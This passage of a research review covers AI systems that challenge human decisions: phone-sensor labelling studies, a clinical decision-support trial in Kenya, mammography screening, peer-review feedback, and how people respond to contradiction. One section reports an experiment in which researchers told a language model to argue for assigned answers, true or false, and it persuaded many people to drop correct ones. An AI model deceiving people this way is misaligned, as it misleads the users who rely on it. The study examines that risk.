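The result therefore depends on who the second person is. In five datasets, the researchers sorted people into thirds by their accuracy when working alone. The tree scored 5.6 to 17 points higher than giving the first person advice when someone from the top third broke the ties, and 1 to 3.3 points lower when someone from the bottom third did. A bank could reserve its most experienced officers for disputed applications.

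These analyses simulated the tiebreaker using answers that people had given without knowing that anyone disagreed. An officer who knows that a case is disputed may judge it differently.

The tree also needs a model whose mistakes differ from the person's. In five of the six datasets in the first paper, people's decisions were more like one another's than like the model's. A skeptical learner trained on one officer's decisions tends to share her mistakes, and no second officer would see the cases they both get wrong. Training the model on several officers' decisions, or on known repayments, would make its agreement with her better evidence that she is right.

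## Did skeptical learners improve decisions when they were tested?

Skeptical learning helped in most simulations, but it made no measurable difference in the one study with real users. The phone studies scored the model that learned from users' answers, because they were meant to produce clean training data, whereas the FRANK tests scored the final decisions, which is closer to what a bank would want to know.

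### Students who were often wrong

Zeni and colleagues used data from 72 students at the University of Trento. For one week, an app asked the students every half hour what they were doing, where and with whom, and recorded their phones' sensor data. For a second week, it recorded only the sensor data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the students answered 17,207 of the 27,111 questions.

To check the students' answers about location, the researchers wrote a program they called the oracle. It identified the university from maps of its buildings. To find a student's home, it took the places the student had labeled "home" and chose the one where they spent most of the night. Everywhere else counted as "other". *Personal Context Recognition from Sensors* (Zhang, 2022), a thesis by one of the researchers, reports that 65 of the 72 students were wrong more than 10% of the time.

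The researchers could not challenge the students after the fact, so they replayed the recordings and used the oracle's answers as the students' replies. Whenever the algorithm challenged an answer, the simulated student gave the true location. Challenges therefore always corrected wrong answers and never changed right answers to wrong ones. The researchers also limited the test to the 42 students who were wrong more than 20% of the time.

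Under these favorable conditions, the skeptical learner reached an F1 score of 0.51 on the last 15% of each student's data, compared with 0.38 for the same learner without challenges. It needed only slightly more questions. When the model had to choose among all thirteen places on the app's list, it scored 0.34 with challenges and 0.26 without. The oracle agreed with the model in most of the challenges.

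These averages hide large differences between students. The model's score was 0.96 for one student and 0.12 for another, for whom it ended up predicting the same place every time. Zhang explains that a long run of identical answers could make the model so confident that it stopped asking questions.

The thesis describes four types of user, each illustrated by one student:

- The inattentive student gave inconsistent answers that were often wrong. Skeptical learning helped most here, because scattered mistakes stood out against what the model had learned.
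- The predictable student was consistently wrong. The model first learned the wrong answers and then began to challenge them. Soon afterward, at around round 190, it started to predict the true locations better than the student's own labels.
- The reliable student was nearly always right. Challenges were rare and neither helped nor harmed the model.
- The tricky student claimed to be at home much more often than was true. The model believed this, seldom objected and almost never uncovered a mistake.

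The predictable student seems to be an exception to the rule that skeptical learners absorb consistent mistakes, probably because the student's replies were simulated. Each time the model objected, it received the true location and trained on it. A real student who misunderstood the question would probably have repeated the wrong answer. The tricky student's case would have been easier to solve with GPS data, which showed "home" in too many places, but the researchers withheld the data from the model because the oracle depended on it.

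Zhang also scored the models against the students' own labels instead of the oracle's. By that measure, challenges made the model worse, as one would expect, because each correction moved the training data away from what the student would have said. Zhang concludes that challenging users is pointless if the aim is to adapt to their point of view.

### How much of the possible gain?

In their 2022 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues used the same student data and again assumed that a challenged student would tell the truth. They compared the skeptical learner with one that never challenged an answer, one that challenged every answer, and one that discarded any answer that conflicted with its prediction. The table shows how often each learner's final predictions gave the right kind of location (home, university, on the move or other), calculated by adding up the correct predictions in the published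 results.

| Student's share of wrong answers | Never challenge | Skeptical learner | Challenge every answer | Discard conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 63% | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| 10–25% | 56% | 63% | 83% | 27% |
| More than 25% | 34% | 45% | 86% | 19% |

Skeptical learning improved the models of careless students much more than those of careful students. For the least reliable group, its F1 score, the researchers' preferred measure, was up to 0.20 higher than that of a model that never challenged students. Most of the improvement came from places that students rarely reported. In the least reliable group, correct predictions of "on the move" rose from 7% to 15% of all test cases. Discarding the examples on which the student and the model disagreed did worst, perhaps because those examples could have corrected the model.

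Zhang and colleagues write that their algorithm came reasonably close to the learner that challenged every answer, with a fraction of the effort. But its share of the possible accuracy gain was slightly smaller than its share of the challenges. For the least reliable students, the skeptical learner made 23% as many challenges and achieved about 21% of the possible gain. For the most reliable, it made 13% as many and achieved about 11%. Random challenges might have done as well, but nobody tested this. The groups may also have been small. The published percentages of students in each group fit a total of 37 students and no other total up to 72. If there were 37 students, the least reliable group had ten.

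### Labelers who repeat their mistakes

Bontempelli and colleagues used a less reliable simulated labeler to test ISGP, the version built on Gaussian processes. The task was to sort artificial data points into six classes. The labeler gave a wrong label either 10% or 40% of the time. When ISGP challenged a wrong label, the second answer was wrong at the same rate, so the labeler corrected 90% of the challenged mistakes at the lower error rate and 60% at the higher one. As in the earlier tests, the labeler never changed a correct label when challenged.

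In every condition, ISGP scored higher than a learner that never challenged labels, but it asked 10 to 20 more questions. When 10% of the labels were wrong, its score was almost indistinguishable from that of a learner that challenged every label. When 40% were wrong, it scored nearly as high as that learner. It made fewer challenges than that learner in both conditions.

The original skeptical learner, built on random forests, scored higher in only one setting, by about 5%, when 10% of labels were wrong and the six classes arrived in random order. When the classes arrived one after another or more labels were wrong, it failed in one of two ways. If the researchers tuned it to match ISGP's score, it requested a label on almost every case. If they limited its requests, its confidence rose too early and it stopped requesting labels.

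On the students' location data, ISGP again scored between the learner that never challenged and the one that always did. It made only about 15 challenges in 200 rounds. The random forest stopped improving after about 70 rounds, while ISGP was still improving at 200.

### The expert who accepted everything

In all these simulations, users kept their right answers however often the model questioned them. Mazzoni and colleagues dropped this assumption when they tested FRANK. They simulated five users with different levels of skill and varied how readily these users accepted the model's challenges. The users labeled records about credit, reoffending and promotion, and the researchers compared the users' final decisions with the outcomes in the data.

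On the credit data, a perfect expert who accepted every challenge from a plain skeptical learner fell from 100% accuracy to 74%, while a user who decided by tossing a coin rose from 50% to 73%. Their results were close because a low threshold makes the learner challenge almost every disagreement, so a user who accepts every challenge almost always ends up with the model's decision. An officer who was right 90% of the time would therefore lose about 16 percentage points, and only someone below about 74% would gain.

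Accepting every challenge also damages the model's training, because when the expert accepts a mistaken challenge, the model trains on its own error. An expert who accepted every challenge lost even more on the reoffending data, as described earlier.

Mazzoni and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped. Simulated users who saw them usually accepted more challenges but did not decide more accurately, so the extra acceptances must have introduced about as many errors as they corrected. The result is weak evidence about people, because the researchers had to decide in advance how an explanation would affect each simulated user. It does show that a higher acceptance rate doesn't mean an explanation improves decisions.

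### What the fairness checks can gain and cost

FRANK's individual check, described earlier, makes the user treat people alike if they differ only in a protected characteristic, such as sex. FRANK also has a group check, which compares how people with different protected characteristics fare overall. Mazzoni and colleagues conclude that FRANK's interventions made the simulated decisions more accurate and fairer, but the gain in accuracy depended on the user, since the perfect expert became less accurate.

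The individual check guarantees consistency, which doesn't always help the person treated worse. If the officer granted a loan to a man and refused an otherwise identical woman, the officer can satisfy the check by refusing both. The check also needs a matching pair, and applicants who differ only in sex may be rare in data with many columns. An officer who treats women worse could avoid detection because the incomes of a man and a woman who otherwise match differ by a few euros.

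Group checks can catch such patterns, but they may lower measured accuracy even when they improve decisions. Suppose past officers approved 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and a simulated expert reproduces those decisions perfectly. Approving 15 more women would equalize the rates but cut the expert's accuracy from 100% to 92.5%, because each new approval counts as a mistake in the test. If the old refusals were discriminatory, some of the new approvals are corrections, but the data can't show how many.

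Fairness scores can mislead in the other direction too. The coin-tosser approves about half of the men and half of the women, so a comparison of approval rates would show little unfairness, even though half the decisions are wrong. On the promotion data, a user who promoted nobody would treat both sexes equally and still be right 92% of the time. A fairness gain therefore has to be read together with accuracy on each class.

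### Four weeks with real users

In 2025, Bontempelli and colleagues published the first test in which the people who gave the labels also answered the challenges. The study draws on a chapter of Bontempelli's 2024 thesis, *Human-Machine Alignment for Context Recognition in the Wild*. Seventy-seven people installed the app, and 58 sent sensor data and answers. All 42 who completed the background questionnaire belonged to the University of Trento's computer science and information engineering department, and 90% of them were men. Anyone who answered at least 75% of the questions received €30.

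For the first three weeks, the app asked participants every half hour where they were. In the second and third weeks, it also sent challenges each evening. Each challenge showed a time and the model's predicted place, and asked whether the place was correct. A participant who said no then chose a place from the list again. In the fourth week, the app stopped asking for locations and showed participants the model's predictions each evening so they could mark the wrong ones.

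On most days, more than half of the challenges went unanswered, because the phone was offline or the participant didn't reply in time. When participants did answer, they chose the model's label in 25% of challenges, kept their original answer in 60% and gave a third answer in 15%. So by their own account, their original answer was wrong in about 40% of these challenges, but the model's label was right in only 25%.

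These corrections didn't improve the model. Its F1 score was practically the same as that of a version that never challenged anyone. All participants received challenges, so this comparison can't show whether expecting a challenge made them more careful in their initial decisions.

Results looked better in the fourth week, when participants left an average of 76% of the predicted locations unmarked, which counted as correct. Bontempelli and colleagues took this as a sign that the model could answer many questions on a user's behalf. But participants had about 30 predictions to check each evening, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have marked only a few of the mistakes. More than half of these evening questions also went unanswered. A program that always guessed "home" might have scored well too, because students spend so much time there, but the study didn't include that comparison.

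The researchers offer several reasons for the lack of improvement. Participants were mostly consistent, perhaps because the study was short and they were asked about only one thing, so the model had little to correct. Many sensor readings were missing because phones didn't support a sensor or participants had switched it off, which weakened the predictions. Participants may also have found the challenges frustrating and rejected them out of habit. The researchers didn't ask participants how they felt, and they recommend doing so in future work.

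The study also left out part of the method. ISGP normally requests a label only when its prediction is uncertain, but sensor data reached the model too slowly for that, so the app requested one roughly every half hour. The results therefore don't show how a complete skeptical learner would perform, and they come from a small group of technically minded students.

### Why the field results were different

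The simulations involved people who were often wrong. Zeni and colleagues picked students who were wrong more than 20% of the time, and the labelers in the ISGP tests were wrong up to 40% of the time. If the field participants were as consistent as the researchers believe, they were more like the careful students in the 2022 test, for whom skeptical learning added only about two percentage points, even with perfect replies. A model that questions careful people will mostly question correct decisions, as the net-gain calculation for the two loan officers showed.

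Simulated users also answer every challenge. ISGP made about 15 challenges in 200 rounds on the earlier student data. If real users answered half of them and changed their label in 40% of those, three of the 200 training examples would change. So few corrections would be unlikely to have a visible effect on the model's score, however well ISGP chose its challenges.

The simulated students always admitted their mistakes, and ISGP's labelers did so 60% or 90% of the time. In the field, participants repeated their original answer in 60% of the challenges they answered, but we can't tell how many of those answers were right. Some participants may have been stubborn or annoyed. Others may have forgotten, since a challenge that arrived at seven in the evening could concern a place they had left before noon. The simulated users' replies had no such delay, because the researchers took them directly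 from the known answers.

Another difference is that the earlier simulations scored the model against the oracle's locations, while the field study scored it against the participants' own labels. Zhang had already found that challenges lower a model's score when it is measured against users' own labels, so the field study was unlikely to detect a benefit even if there was one. The 25% figure has the same weakness, because it counts the model as right only when the participant agreed. The researchers chose location partly because GPS coordinates could confirm when someone was at home or at the university, but their published comparison doesn't use those coordinates. Rescoring the two models against the coordinates would show whether the challenges failed or had an effect that the original scoring didn't detect.

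## What happened when models checked professionals' work?

Studies of models that check professionals' work have been much larger than the phone studies. The main cases come from Kenyan clinics, German breast screening and the peer review of a research conference. In each one, a professional decides first and a model then flags the decision or does nothing, as in skeptical learning. But these models compare the professional's work with an outside standard, such as treatment guidelines or past cases of confirmed cancer, instead of learning from the person they check. They can therefore flag a mistake that she makes every time.

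### A traffic light in the medical record

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda began letting officers request comments from a language model by pressing a button in its electronic records.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which officers had pressed the button. In 62% of these visits, the officer changed nothing in response. The physicians had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, and the officers fully or partly removed the risk in only 118 of them (22%). The physicians also judged 115 of the model's responses potentially harmful, and that advice appeared in the final notes in 67 of those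 cases (58%).

The researchers conclude that officers were more likely to act on harmful advice than on good advice, but the two percentages aren't quite comparable. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious harmful responses, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes. An officer follows that kind of advice by leaving her plan as it is, whereas following good advice means changing it.

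In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs on its own. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how this version of AI Consult works. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the officer finishes one and moves on, the program sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action:

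- Green means no concerns, and she sees a checkmark.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, and she sees a bell that she can click or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem, and she must acknowledge a pop-up before she can continue. She can still keep her decision.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

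AI Consult's thresholds are definitions and examples in the language model's instructions, so Penda adjusts them by rewriting the text. The system has no skepticality score and keeps no track records. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. In early tests, missing details of the patient's history also triggered one, but these alerts came so often that acting on them would have changed how the clinics worked. Penda relaxed that threshold to avoid alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings.

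Timing was just as difficult. Penda first tried checking the record only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained her plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking each field as she left it solved this, but acknowledging a red alert also counted as leaving a field, so the program checked notes she was still writing and could produce another red alert. Penda fixed this before launch. When many clinicians used the program at once, it became too slow to give advice before they moved on, and engineers had to bring the average response time below three seconds. Without the green checkmark, clinicians also waited in case an alert was on its way.

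### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, the program ran in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups they list add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

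A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results from March onward, after a one-month introduction.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. For treatment, the rates were about 57% and 49%. Challenges do more good when errors are this common, as the net-gain calculation for the two loan officers showed. But the ratings were imprecise. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair by the usual statistical standard.

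Installing the tool did little by itself. At first, about 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then had experienced users coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% afterward.

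The share of visits in which a clinician's first draft drew a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning, since they wrote these first drafts before the model had commented on that part of the record.

The clinicians may have learned to practice better medicine, take better notes or both. By the end of the study, notes in the group with the tool were about 20% longer than in the other group. The physicians saw only the notes, so an officer who had always asked about allergies but now wrote down the answer would appear to make fewer errors. Language models that rated the same kind of notes found a larger benefit than the physicians did. In GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, treatment errors fell by 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have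 adapted their notes to suit a language model.

Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond.

For two patients who died during the study, the program produced red alerts that might have prevented the death if a clinician had seen and acted on them. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the shadow group, which wasn't shown the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool, but at an early stage when red alerts didn't appear reliably.

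### A trial that followed the patients

Four days after that study ended, a mostly different team began a trial to find out whether patients did better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues report that OpenAI had no role in the trial.

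The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% without it (94 of 4,654). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear difference.

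The adjusted and unadjusted results can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another, Pipeline, contributed 90 and 585. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |
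| Clinic B | 6 of 600 (1.0%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
| Both clinics | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 26 of 1,200 (2.2%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are more common.

The quality of the notes did clearly improve. Six family physicians rated 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed that advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians considered the officer's response to the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

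### How care can improve without changing outcomes

This may be partly because the notes improved more than the care. The program let officers copy the model's suggestions into their notes, which could make a plan look more thorough without changing what the patient received. Some decisions hardly changed. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without. Officers diagnosed high blood pressure about as often with the tool as without it.

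Many real errors also have no effect within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston notes that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. A patient given an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold will usually recover anyway, and the harm comes later, through wasted money and resistant bacteria. The infant with the heart defect might also have gone home undiagnosed and had no further trouble for 14 days.

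Counting return visits can make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they thought they needed.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. If failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, a group of this size would have about 82 failures instead of 94, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a fall of that size would take about 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, another co-author, similarly told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take 139,000.

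The comparison may also have understated the benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study and might have kept the habits they learned. The trial also added no incentives to follow the alerts, whereas in the earlier study the tool's effects were clearest after Penda began coaching and ranking clinicians.

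Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. This makes a large benefit unlikely, but even a small one could justify a tool whose language model costs four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, which would more than pay for the language model, though not necessarily for building and maintaining the system. Hospitalizations and deaths were similar in the two groups, at 0.3% with the tool and 0.4% without, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

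### A second look at mammograms

In breast screening, further tests can show whether an alert was right. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the scans with at least one senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests.

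The software in PRAIM, made by the German company Vara, labels more than half of the examinations "normal" before anyone reads them. It also has a safety net for scans it scores as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads these without help. If she judges one normal, the software shows an alert, marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The table covers the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

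| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Software scored the scans as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged them normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, and 9% of all the alerts they saw led to a cancer diagnosis. Most alerts were therefore probably false, as expected when radiologists rarely miss a cancer. The safety net can still be worthwhile because a missed cancer is much worse than a needless second look. It also targets only 1.5% of examinations. After a radiologist accepted an alert, colleagues discussed the case, and they dismissed half of these cases before the woman had to return. Of the 541 recalls, 337 were of women without cancer. The other 38% found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the group with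 the software.

Of the 204 cancers, only those on scans that the second radiologist had also judged normal would otherwise have been missed, although Eisemann and colleagues write that all 204 would have been.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. The safety net's 204 cancers come to about 0.8 per 1,000, which could account for most of the difference. The adjusted recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

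These comparisons depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for the examinations already labeled "normal" and switched to another program for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. The researchers' checks of their method gave results similar to those of the main analysis, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

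Finding more cancers also doesn't guarantee that women live longer. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue and may never invade it. Treating it may prevent a dangerous cancer, or it may put a woman through surgery she didn't need. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to see whether fewer cancers appeared between screenings. The follow-up could also show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right.

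### Feedback for peer reviewers

Peer review has no test like a biopsy to show who was right, so it is harder to tell whether a challenge improved a review. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized study at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. The system used in the study checked reviews for vague criticism, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewers' scores and did not comment on whether to accept the paper.

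An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system produced comments that only the reviewer and the conference organizers could see. It used two separate calls to the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to draft comments, then further calls to merge the drafts, remove inaccurate or petty comments and format the rest. The system sent the result only if it passed four automated quality tests. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. The feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

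The researchers randomly selected half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 reviews received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. They acted on about 18% of all suggestions, according to a language model's comparison of the reviews before and after.

Two AI researchers then compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these pairs from cases where reviewers acted on more than 60% of the suggestions. The result shows that reviews usually got better when reviewers took most of the advice, but the average review may have improved less. Length may also have influenced the judges, since reviews revised after feedback grew by about 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people tend to favor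 longer reviews.

The feedback also affected the later discussion. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected to receive feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not have shown whether the decisions were better, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance.

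### Changed decisions, better ratings and better outcomes

The studies measured success at different points between the alert and its eventual effect.

| Study | Did people change their decisions? | Did experts rate the work better? | Did outcomes improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, AI Consult | Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits, compared with 40% without the tool | Yes: 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No clear difference in how patients felt |
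| Agweyu and colleagues, AI Consult trial | Officers at least partly followed 77% of the red alerts reviewed | Yes: better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes | No clear difference in treatment failure |
| Eisemann and colleagues, PRAIM | Radiologists accepted 48% of alerts | Not measured | More cancers found; effect on later illness unknown |
| Thakkar and colleagues, ICLR | Reviewers revised 27% of reviews, compared with 9% without feedback | Yes, in 89 of 100 selected pairs | No clear difference in acceptance, and no measure of whether decisions were right |

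Changed decisions are the easiest outcome to count but the least informative, because people can accept bad advice as well as good. Expert ratings are better evidence, but the experts in the clinics and at the conference were judging text that a language model had helped to shape. The clinic ratings would be more convincing if the experts had also observed some visits or examined the patients themselves.

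PRAIM provides the best evidence that individual challenges were right, because a tissue sample confirmed each of the 204 diagnoses. But its comparison of the two groups is weaker than the AI Consult trial's, which assigned the tool at random and measured how patients fared. A trial that randomly showed or hid individual safety-net alerts and followed the women for several years would combine these strengths. It would also separate the effects of the challenges and the "normal" labels, which PRAIM tested together.

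## How do people respond when a model contradicts them?

In the phone study, many challenges went unanswered, and nobody could tell how many of the replies were right. When the correct answers are known, researchers can distinguish four responses: rightly changing an answer after a correct challenge, wrongly dismissing a correct challenge, rightly keeping an answer after a mistaken challenge, and wrongly giving in to a mistaken challenge.

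### How often people change their minds

Three recent experiments recorded people's own answers before a model disagreed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) asked people to predict incomes, reoffending and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about science, logic and probability, and instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, to argue for an assigned answer in a text conversation, whether or not it was right.

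The table adds the pooled rates that Berger and colleagues found in ten datasets. They had to estimate some of these rates from people who worked without advice. Each task had two possible answers, so anyone who didn't switch kept their first answer. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of challenges that must be correct before challenging people does more good than harm, if all mistakes are equally bad.

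| Experiment | Switched when the model was right | Switched when the model was wrong | Challenges that must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 37% |
| Spillner and colleagues, student dropout | 48% | 34% | 41% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, income | 59% | 51% | 46% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, reoffending | 36% | 27% | 43% |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, dating | 42% | 44% | 51% |
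| Jones and colleagues, first conversation | 84% | 57% | 40% |

None of these groups did as well as the invented loan officer, for whom only 22% of the challenges had to be true. The groups differed greatly in how readily they switched, but the share was at least 37% for all of them.

Berger and colleagues separately measured how willing people were to switch to the model's answer and how well they could tell good advice from bad. In their hotel-review data, the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people would have done better just by accepting more advice. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the model 84%, so accepting more advice would have helped little, and people needed to get better at spotting the model's mistakes.

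### Confidence and experience

People give in more easily when they are unsure. When Jones and colleagues picked the questions that people had answered with the least confidence, the language model changed their minds 79% of the time in one experiment and about 89% in another. In a third experiment, with 420 students, they picked the correct answer that each person was most confident in (95% on average), and the model still talked 42% of people out of it. Conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average. But the researchers had told the model to persuade people with any argument, true or false, so an honest model might persuade fewer people.

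Spillner and colleagues found that people who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up. Deciding first may therefore make people more likely to reject a model's challenge, whether or not the challenge is correct.

Professional experience can have the same two effects. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors diagnose 100 pictures of eardrums, then diagnose them again three months later with a model's labels beside them. When the label differed from their original diagnosis, professors adopted it 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. The model was right about 95% of the pictures, so the professors lost accuracy by resisting it. They started well ahead of the senior residents but finished behind them, at 89.7% compared with 93.8%. The doctors might have changed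 some diagnoses after three months even without the labels, so these rates are less precise than those from a single sitting.

Experience helps people resist wrong advice from a model. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points among both students and participants as a whole. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points among students but only 4.8 points overall. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

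### When the model suspects a lie

The content of a challenge can matter as much as its accuracy. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether short accounts of hospital stays, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. Each person read ten accounts with verdicts from an invented AI lie detector. The verdicts and the participants' own judgments used the same scale, from −50 (surely a lie) to +50 (surely true). The researchers told about half the participants that the detector was 54% accurate and told the rest 89%.

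People's answers were on average 19 points closer to the "true" end than the detector's verdict when it judged an account a lie, but only 5 points closer to the "lie" end when it judged an account true. The gap between people's answers and the verdict widened as the detector became more confident, especially when it indicated a lie. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations of lying.

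The scale explains part of this result, because a verdict of −45 leaves far more room for disagreement in the direction of "true" than a verdict of −5. Adding the published gaps to the midpoint of each range of verdicts gives people's approximate answers.

| Detector's verdict | People's answer, detector 54% accurate | People's answer, detector 89% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident lie (about −45) | −6 | −19 |
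| Unsure, leaning toward lie (about −5) | +1 | +3 |
| Unsure, leaning toward true (about +5) | +11 | +13 |
| Very confident true (about +45) | +22 | +30 |

A confident accusation moved people toward "lie", and moved them further when they believed the detector was accurate, but not all the way. Their answers also leaned toward "true" by roughly 5 to 8 points at every level of confidence, which looks like a steady reluctance to accuse, not evidence that confident accusations backfired.

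Loconte and colleagues propose two reasons for the resistance. People usually assume that others are honest and know that a false accusation does harm. They also overrate their own ability to spot lies, and participants who thought they could outperform the detector departed from its judgments more often. Departing from a good detector made people's judgments worse. Given one true and one false account, the 89% detector would rate the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, while the people using it would do so about 76% of the time.

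The participants saw the verdict before they judged, so the study doesn't measure how often an accusation would reverse a decision already made. It suggests that a loan officer will need stronger evidence to accept "this applicant may have invented his income" than "this income is probably genuine". A program that challenges approvals on suspicion of fraud should show the officer its evidence, because a high confidence figure alone may not persuade her.

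### When several models agree

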